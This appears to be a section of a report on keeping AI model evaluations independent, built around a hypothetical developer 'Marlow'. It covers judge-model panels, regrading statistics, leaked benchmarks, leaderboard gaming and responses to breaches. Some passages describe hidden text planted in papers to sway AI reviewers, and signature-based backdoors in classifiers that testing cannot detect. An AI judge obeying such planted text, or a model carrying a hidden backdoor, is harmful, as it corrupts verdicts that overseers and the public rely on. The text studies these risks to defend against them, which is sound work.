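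Panels do much less to prevent ordinary mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families questions about how two statements relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. For each question, 100 people had already given an answer, and Kohli took the majority view as correct. The nine judges tended to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

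n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, three judges provide about 1.7 independent votes, so the next six add only 0.5. On one set of questions, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reached a similar estimate of 2.6 independent votes from 21 judge configurations, though its panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated more within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), which is a reason to add a judge from a different maker rather than another from the same one.

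Two or three judges are enough for most audits. Their main use is to show the auditor which answers need a closer look.

### Two judges and 12 disputed answers

Suppose the auditor gives 100 of Marlow 5's answers to judges A and B, which come from different makers. Marlow used text from B's maker in training. The judges decide whether each set of instructions would work:

| | B: works | B: does not work |
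|---|---|---|
| **A: works** | 43 | 3 |
| **A: does not work** | 9 | 45 |

Judges A and B disagree on 12 answers. A passes 46 answers and B passes 52, so the choice of judge determines whether Marlow 5 counts as dangerous. B passed nine of the 12 disputed answers, which is only weak evidence of a real difference between the judges, because 12 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven about 15% of the time.

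Specialists then grade the 12 disputed answers without seeing either verdict. They find that four would work: two of the nine that only B passed, and two of the three that only A passed. A was therefore wrong three times and B nine times. If both judges are right about the other 88, the true score is 47.

B may favour answers that resemble those of its own maker's models, which is called preference leakage, or it may be lenient with all answers. The auditor can find out which by giving both judges answers from a model with no ties to either maker. If B again passes about six more in 100 than A, it is probably lenient. If the gap disappears in a test of several hundred answers, preference leakage becomes the more likely explanation.

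The 88 answers on which the judges agree are harder to interpret. Let x be the number of these that both judges got wrong, so that A makes 3 + x mistakes in total and B makes 9 + x. If their mistakes were independent, x would equal (3 + x)(9 + x) / 100, which gives about 0.3, and the auditor could expect nearly all 88 verdicts to be right.

Real judges share far more mistakes than that. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. At that rate, A and B would both be wrong on about eight of the 88. If all eight were working instructions that both judges had rejected, perhaps because they had learned from the same outdated textbook, the true score would be 55 instead of 47. Marlow 5 would then count as dangerous, and reviewing the disputed answers would not have revealed it.

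Specialists therefore have to check some of the agreed answers as well. If eight of the 88 are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an almost 90% chance of including at least one of them.

### How many answers people should regrade

The sample size needed depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 120 comparisons to detect a moderate bias towards one model's answers. Correcting the final score takes a larger sample. Suppose the judge passes 46% of Marlow 5's 40,000 answers, and the biologists grade a random 2,000 of them. In that sample, the judge passes 45% and the biologists pass 51%. The auditor can add the 6-point difference to the judge's overall figure and report 52%.

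If the judge and the biologists disagree on a tenth of the sample, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Without the judge, the biologists would have to grade roughly 5,000 answers to get the same precision. The reduction in grading depends on the quality of the judge. Kohli cites a proof that a judge no more capable than the model under test can at best halve the number of human grades needed. This is a serious limit for audits of the most advanced models, because a more capable judge may not exist.

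The sample has to be random. If two judges disagree on 12% of 40,000 answers, there will be 4,800 disputed answers, too many for the biologists to grade. They can grade some disputed answers and some agreed ones, but the auditor must then weight the two groups by their real shares, 12% and 88%.

Human grades contain errors too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons, and the team had already excluded a third for poor quality. Two biologists should therefore grade each answer separately, and a third should settle any differences. That doubles the cost of the check, but with only one biologist, that person's mistakes would look like the judge's.

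### Text addressed to the judge

Hidden messages to AI reviewers became widely known in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that used white or tiny text to ask AI tools for favourable reviews (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*). Nature then found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries (Smithsonian Magazine, *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*).

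Some authors called the messages a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) rejects this defence because the messages consistently served their authors' interests. A trap only needs to make the AI leave a recognisable mark, so the messages did not need to request praise.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same distinction. Its 2025 ruling, which Willison (2025) reproduces, treats a hidden request for a good review as misconduct but allows hidden text that only detects AI use. ICML held that its ban on reviewers using AI did not excuse authors who hid such requests, just as a ban on reviewers taking bribes does not excuse an author who offers one. The Connecticut judge in the Elliott case later took the same view of a failed attempt. APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*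 (2025) reports that, according to one author, a conference rejected a paper over a hidden message that its rules did not explicitly forbid. An evaluation contract should state the rule in advance.

ICML 2026 put hidden instructions into every submission to catch AI-written reviews, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI. An auditor can test its own judge in a similar way, by adding a harmless instruction to copies of a few answers and checking whether the judge follows it. Models differ greatly in how easily such text sways them, so the auditor should run this test when choosing a judge.

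Screening tools look for the hidden text itself. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes one that compares the text a computer extracts from a document with what a person would see. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI model, then makes an image of that part of the page and reads it with text recognition. Words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image are hidden. The method works however the author hid them.

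PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, 65 of them CVs. It gave three false alarms among the 3,257 papers that ICML accepted in 2025. But Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases typical of such messages, and PhantomLint searches for similar phrases, so it may do worse on unusual wording. It found no hidden messages in the accepted ICML papers, although the conference's organisers had reported some. The authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

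For Marlow's answers, the auditor can convert everything to plain text and show the judge only what a human grader would see. This removes hidden text but leaves visible persuasion, such as a claim that experts have already approved the answer. When a screening tool or a grader flags such a passage, the auditor can score the answer with and without it. If the verdict changes, the auditor should use the verdict for the version without the passage and state in the report how often this happened. A flattering style is harder to remove because it runs through the whole answer, and no screening tool will flag it.

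### The international guidance of July 2026

The network's guidance is the closest thing to an official standard for this work, but it deals mainly with accuracy and contains little about independence from the developer. It appeared on 24 July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

| Choice | July 2026 guidance | Procedure for Marlow 5 |
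|---|---|---|
| Maker of the judge | No rule | No model from Marlow's family; Marlow lists the models it used in training |
| Version | Record the version, provider and settings; use the same graders for all models compared | Fix the version for the whole evaluation and rescore stored answers daily |
| Grading prompt | Record it; keep the answers used for revisions separate from the final set | The auditor writes it, the overseer holds a dated copy, and the auditor publishes it with the report |
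| Several judges | Consider them, and measure their agreement | Two or three from different makers; specialists check both disputed and agreed answers |
| Human regrading | A representative sample, with no set size | A random sample large enough to correct the score, with two graders per answer |
| Text addressed to the judge | No specific advice | Screen for it, and score flagged answers with and without it |

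The guidance also excludes tests that need specialist knowledge to grade, so much of Marlow's biology audit falls outside its scope. It acknowledges that small evaluators can't do everything but doesn't specify what they should do first. Having people regrade a random sample is the best candidate, because it can reveal a wrong score whether the cause is self-preference, leakage, a changed version or a planted sentence. Recording the version and prompt costs almost nothing and should come next. A second judge is worth paying for only once the auditor has specialists to settle disagreements between the judges.

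## Finding a breach afterwards and responding to it

Suppose that a month after the auditor publishes its report on Marlow 5, a former Marlow employee tells the overseer that Marlow's head of safety called the auditor to object to the word "substantial". To find out whether the call led the auditor to publish "moderate" instead, the overseer would have to compare the report with the one the auditor would have written without the call. Earlier drafts are the closest substitute, but auditors also change words overnight for good reasons. The lead auditor may also sincerely misremember Marlow's argument as her own.

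Honest auditors also disagree with one another. In the earlier example, Marlow 5's true pass rate on dangerous tasks was 54%, and honest results varied around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, so an honest auditor would report 48% or less in about one in nine audits. Suppose the overseer knew this, and also knew that one auditor in ten gives way to pressure and that giving way lowers the expected result by 6 points. Even with this information, which a real overseer wouldn't have, a result of 48% would raise the probability of influence from 10% to only 19%, because that result is about twice as likely from an auditor who gave way as from one who didn't.

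### How many verdicts a test needs

Statistics can reveal influence if there are enough verdicts to compare. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two independent samples with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlighted, a fall from 33.1% to 23.3% in a judge model's rate of "unsafe" labels, takes about 330 responses in each group to detect:

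n = 7.85 × 0.400 / 0.098² ≈ 330

Detecting a fall of 2 points, from 33.1% to 31.1%, takes a sample of about 8,500 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The formula can't be applied to the auditor's report on Marlow 5, because the report contains only one overall verdict. A researcher could instead pool many audits. If private calls raised the share of favourable verdicts from 50% to 70%, detecting the difference would take about 90 audits with calls and 90 without, but the field has only a few dozen organisations. The result could also mislead, because developers probably call most often about their worst models. Audits with calls might therefore end in harsher verdicts than the rest, even if every call made the verdict more favourable.

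The Gujarat researchers escaped this problem because they had hundreds of factories, assigned them at random and measured the pollution themselves.

### Running a judge model again

A judge model can grade the same answers again with no memory of the first time. If the auditor kept the model version, the full prompt and the answers, the overseer can change one input and see which verdicts change.

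Suppose the overseer learns that a Marlow engineer privately persuaded the auditor's programmer to add a sentence to the grading prompt: "Count instructions as working only if every step is complete." The overseer draws 1,000 stored answers at random and runs the judge on them twice with the added sentence and once without it. The two identical runs differ on 12 answers, six in each direction, which shows the judge's ordinary variation. Removing the sentence changes 50 verdicts, 42 from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail. This raises the pass rate from 47.2% to 50.6% and puts Marlow 5 over the 50% line. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a million times.

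Using the same answers in every run makes the test much more sensitive, because differences between the answers can't obscure the effect. If a change moves 3% of verdicts one way and 1% the other, about 780 answers are enough to detect the net shift of 2 points. Detecting it with two separate samples would take 17,000 answers in total.

Some edits have obvious effects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reran four judge models after replacing a strict scoring guide with a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, almost all from unsafe to safe. The judges were following the guide they were given. A large shift therefore shows that a sentence affected the verdicts, but somebody still has to decide whether it was a fair instruction and whether Marlow should have suggested it in private.

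Small reruns can miss small effects. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found, in 24 matched pairs, that judges given an incomplete record alongside the texts missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these faults, but their earlier false alarms also returned. Rewording the gap restored none of the catches, but the researchers note that 24 pairs are too few to rule out a small effect of wording. Even if no verdict changes in 24 pairs, the true rate of change could be as high as 12%. An overseer who suspects that Marlow gave the judge a selective record could run the same kind of test with several hundred answers.

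Reruns have two other limits. The overseer can test only inputs that somebody thought to question, and if the judge's maker trained a bias into the model, there is no input to remove.

### Planted behaviour that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that testing can't find some planted behaviour. They studied backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

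The main construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the finished model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves as before. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), as long as forging a signature would take impractically long.

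A tester who has the model's complete files is harder to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden from such a tester, but only in two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs rest on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve, and they don't cover large language models, which are much more complicated.

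A judge that marks answers as "works" or "does not work" is a classifier, so good results on thousands of test questions can't rule out a backdoor. That doesn't mean any real judge has one, and auditors can still find ordinary biases such as self-preference, because these affect ordinary answers. To exploit a backdoor in the audit, Marlow would need access to the judge's construction and a way to make Marlow 5 write valid signatures into its answers. Choosing a judge from an unrelated company makes this very difficult unless the two companies collude.

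Using a backdoor also produces wrong verdicts, which people can find without discovering the backdoor itself. If it changed 6% of the verdicts, a random sample of 100 answers would almost certainly include at least one changed verdict, and specialists could regrade the sample and use the results to correct the overall score.

Disabling a backdoor without finding it is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

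Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about attackers who can only plant wrongly labelled examples in the training data. Such an attack works only if the model learns the secret rule from those examples, so a defender with the model's complete files and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender first has to obtain the examples. The proof also doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, or a company that builds the judge itself and can alter the model directly.

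### FrontierMath's sponsor

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except those to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model in December. When Epoch AI did disclose the funding, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

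The arrangement became a public controversy after a contractor complained in a forum post that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Besiroglu blamed the contract for the late disclosure, but Epoch AI itself has said that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

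FrontierMath scores could not have revealed who paid for the problems, but withholding some solutions from OpenAI later allowed a partial check of whether its access had helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. On the hardest tier, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, solving 55% of those 20 compared with 25% of the 28 OpenAI had. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had also done better on the hardest problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, a result that Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting".

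These results are consistent with OpenAI having kept its promise, but they are too few to rule out a modest advantage. By the formula above, detecting a difference between 52% and 42% takes about 390 problems in each group. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. The problems were also unreliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them.

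### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking that AI companies follow closely. In November 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere asked the operators why one of the company's models was appearing in so few comparisons. During these conversations, the researchers learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

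A developer could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

The best of several scores tends to be too high even if nobody tampers with a vote. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who sees only that score can't tell whether the model is slightly better or the copy was lucky.

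Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

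Arena is right that the gap between the identical copies was within normal variation, but a developer who is allowed to pick the higher of two such scores benefits from that variation. The size of the effect is less certain than *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and Arena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. Several of the researchers work for a company that competes on the leaderboard, which they disclose.

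New votes remove the luck from a score, but private testing may also give a developer a more lasting advantage. Each private version collects more of visitors' questions, which the developer can train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answers that the test uses a judge model and 500 fixed questions, so the result may not apply to votes by real visitors.

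### Leaked inspections at KPMG

In the third case, the leak came from inside the evaluator. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. After the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, KPMG hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him.

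According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), PCAOB inspector Jeffrey Wada phoned a former colleague at KPMG in March 2016 and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its audit reports, but its rules gave staff 45 days to complete the files. Senior staff used the time to review the papers for seven banks and suggest changes, and hid the reason from colleagues. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that the official who leaked the plans was looking for a job at KPMG at the time.

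The inspections went well. The PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked the banks' general reserves for bad loans, though it had often done so in earlier years. It singled out two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events" and wanted to learn what had made them so good. One of the KPMG partners involved worried that the firm would struggle to explain a return to its usual results if the leaks stopped.

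The scheme ended in February 2017, when KPMG obtained a list of 47 planned inspections. Sweet warned one partner about her inspection in a way that made the partner suspect a leak. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

The board then inspected ten other bank audits for 2016 and found deficiencies in six. The contrast suggests that the leak produced the clean results, although the banks were different and the inspectors now knew that KPMG had cheated.

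Nobody discovered the arrangement from the verdicts in any of the three cases. At KPMG, the influenced verdicts looked like evidence of good work. Influence can show up in a large enough set of results, as it did when the Gujarat readings clustered just below the legal limit. But an evaluator who waits for that kind of evidence will miss most breaches. These three cases can't show how common secret influence is, because any such comparison leaves out the cases that nobody exposed.

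### What to do after a breach

Once the overseer knows the call took place, it can carry out most of the response without waiting for proof that the call changed the verdict.

| Step | Timing | Who can impose it today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve records | The same day | The evaluator, for its own files; an overseer with a contractual right, or a court, for the developer's |
| 2. Put the communication on record | Within days | The evaluator, unless its contract forbids publication |
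| 3. Replace the evaluator | Before anyone makes another judgment | The evaluator can reassign its staff; the developer can hire another organisation; an outside body can do so only if the contract says so |
| 4. Regrade | Within weeks | Anyone with lawful access to the stored answers; new tests need the developer's cooperation |
| 5. Mark or withdraw the verdict | A notice at once, a decision after regrading | The evaluator or leaderboard operator, on its own pages; the developer, in its system card |
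| 6. Penalise | Once the facts are clear | Whoever the contract names; employers, for their own staff; courts and regulators, where a law applies |

The overseer should copy the shared mailbox, the drafts and the grading prompts before telling anyone about the complaint, in case someone deletes evidence. After KPMG staff cheated on internal training exams, the firm ordered them to keep their records, but one partner deleted the relevant text messages and urged a colleague to call the deletion an accident. If the evaluation used a hosted judge model, the auditor should ask its provider to keep that version available, because the evaluation can't be rerun without it.

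For the second step, the auditor can publish the forbidden message and every reply, as US agency officials must, but leave out any dangerous details. The replies matter because a reply such as "I'll look at that word again" shows more about a call's effect than the call itself does. The auditor should also write directly to the state health agency and anyone else known to have relied on the report.

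Replacing the whole audit organisation is usually excessive, and it may be impossible because there are so few qualified evaluators. The staff who ran the tests never heard from Marlow's head of safety and can continue. Somebody else should take over the lead auditor's part in the verdict, even if she did nothing wrong, because no one, including her, can tell how the call affected her. Marlow should have no say in choosing the replacement, because otherwise it could phone a strict auditor to have her replaced by someone it prefers.

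The regraders should be people or models that have had no contact with Marlow about the evaluation. They receive the stored answers and the last version of the scoring guide from before the breach, but not the earlier scores. If the dispute is about wording, the overseer can give five specialists the findings without a conclusion and ask each to choose "slight", "moderate" or "substantial".

If four of the five choose "substantial", the auditor should restore that word. This wouldn't prove that the call had changed it, because if honest specialists were evenly split between "moderate" and "substantial", at least four of five would choose "substantial" about 19% of the time. But readers mainly need a reliable verdict, and regrading gives them one whatever caused the difference.

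Regrading can't fix an evaluation if Marlow influenced which tests were chosen. If Marlow privately persuaded the auditor to drop the hardest tasks, new graders will reach the same misleading score from the tasks that remain. The auditor has to run the missing tests or, if Marlow refuses access to the model, withdraw the verdict and explain why.

Epoch AI set a good example of how to mark a verdict as under review when it found faulty problems in its benchmark. On 11 May 2026 it posted a dated notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. It released the new version a month later and kept the old version's page, labelled "v1, old", so anyone who had cited an old score could see that it came from a replaced version.

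Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, includes measures that a leaderboard operator can impose on its own authority. Arena labels a score preliminary if the votes predate the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. If a developer releases a different version from the one it tested under Arena's early-access scheme, Arena removes the model until it has tested the new version. Arena hasn't adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every private score permanently. It reports those scores only to the developer, so readers don't learn how many versions a developer tried.

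An auditor has less power than Arena because most people will read the auditor's verdict in Marlow's system card. The contract should therefore require Marlow to attach the auditor's notice wherever it quotes the verdict.

### Penalties that lasted and penalties that did not

KPMG agreed to pay $50 million for the leaks and the exam cheating together, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls. The PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000, its largest penalty for an individual in a settled case, for failing to supervise the people involved.

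The criminal cases eventually failed. In 2019, a court convicted Wada and a KPMG partner of wire fraud on the theory that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property. An appeals court later decided in another case that similar confidential government information was not property, and prosecutors conceded that they could not support the convictions. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the appeals court then sent the case back for dismissal. A judge later threw out the convictions of others who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

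The penalties against KPMG and its former head of audit were based on rules for accountants, whereas the wire-fraud convictions depended on stretching a general law to cover a leak. AI evaluation is closer to the second case, because no regulator has the SEC's power over people who try to influence evaluators. A contract can name each forbidden act and its penalty, so that nobody has to argue later about whether a list of test questions is property. It can also set penalties large enough to deter breaches, and how large that is depends on how likely the overseer is to discover one. But contracts bind only the organisations that sign them, so penalties for individual executives or for outsiders who interfere will need legislation.

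### Accidents and staged breaches

Most breaches will probably be small. For example, a Marlow engineer might meet one of the graders at a conference and say that the biology tasks seem unfair, perhaps without knowing that she is talking to a grader. This breaks the contact ban, but no penalty is needed if either of them reports the remark within a day. The overseer can add it to the log and have someone else regrade only the answers that the grader scored after hearing it.

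The overseer should treat a breach more severely if the person tried to hide it, if similar remarks recur or if the message contained an offer or a threat. Prompt reporting should count in a developer's favour. The SEC took into account that KPMG itself had reported the misconduct and had shortened the period for completing audit files from 45 days to two business days. The reduction in penalty shouldn't be so large that a developer can profit by breaking the rule and then confessing.

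A developer might also stage a breach to discard an unwelcome result. Suppose the auditor is about to report that Marlow 5 passes 54% of the dangerous tasks. Marlow's head of safety calls the lead auditor and makes a clumsy attempt to influence the result. Marlow then announces that the call has compromised the audit and asks for a new one. Given the spread of honest results described above, one audit has a 21% chance of coming in below the 50% line. The chance of getting such a result rises to 38% if the developer can discard a bad result and try once more.

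To remove this advantage, a breach by the developer should never cancel a verdict against it. The verdict stays in force, with a notice, and changes only if the regraders identify specific errors. A favourable verdict should be suspended until the regraders finish, because Marlow would otherwise keep benefiting from a result it may have influenced.

Marlow's competitors or critics could abuse that rule by sending the auditor a message in Marlow's name, leaking it and getting a favourable verdict suspended just before a launch. The overseer should therefore suspend a verdict only after tracing the message to Marlow, which is easier if all genuine messages go through one mailbox. Until then, a notice that the overseer is investigating is enough. If it does suspend the verdict, it should set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for the regrading.

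Penalties need stronger proof than suspension does. The rule for US Department of Agriculture hearings, printed in eCFR's *Ex parte communications*, allows a decision against a party over a forbidden message only if the party knowingly sent it or knowingly caused someone else to send it. By that standard, Marlow would not be penalized for a forged message or for a customer who phoned the auditor unprompted, but it would face the full penalty if it had asked the customer to call.
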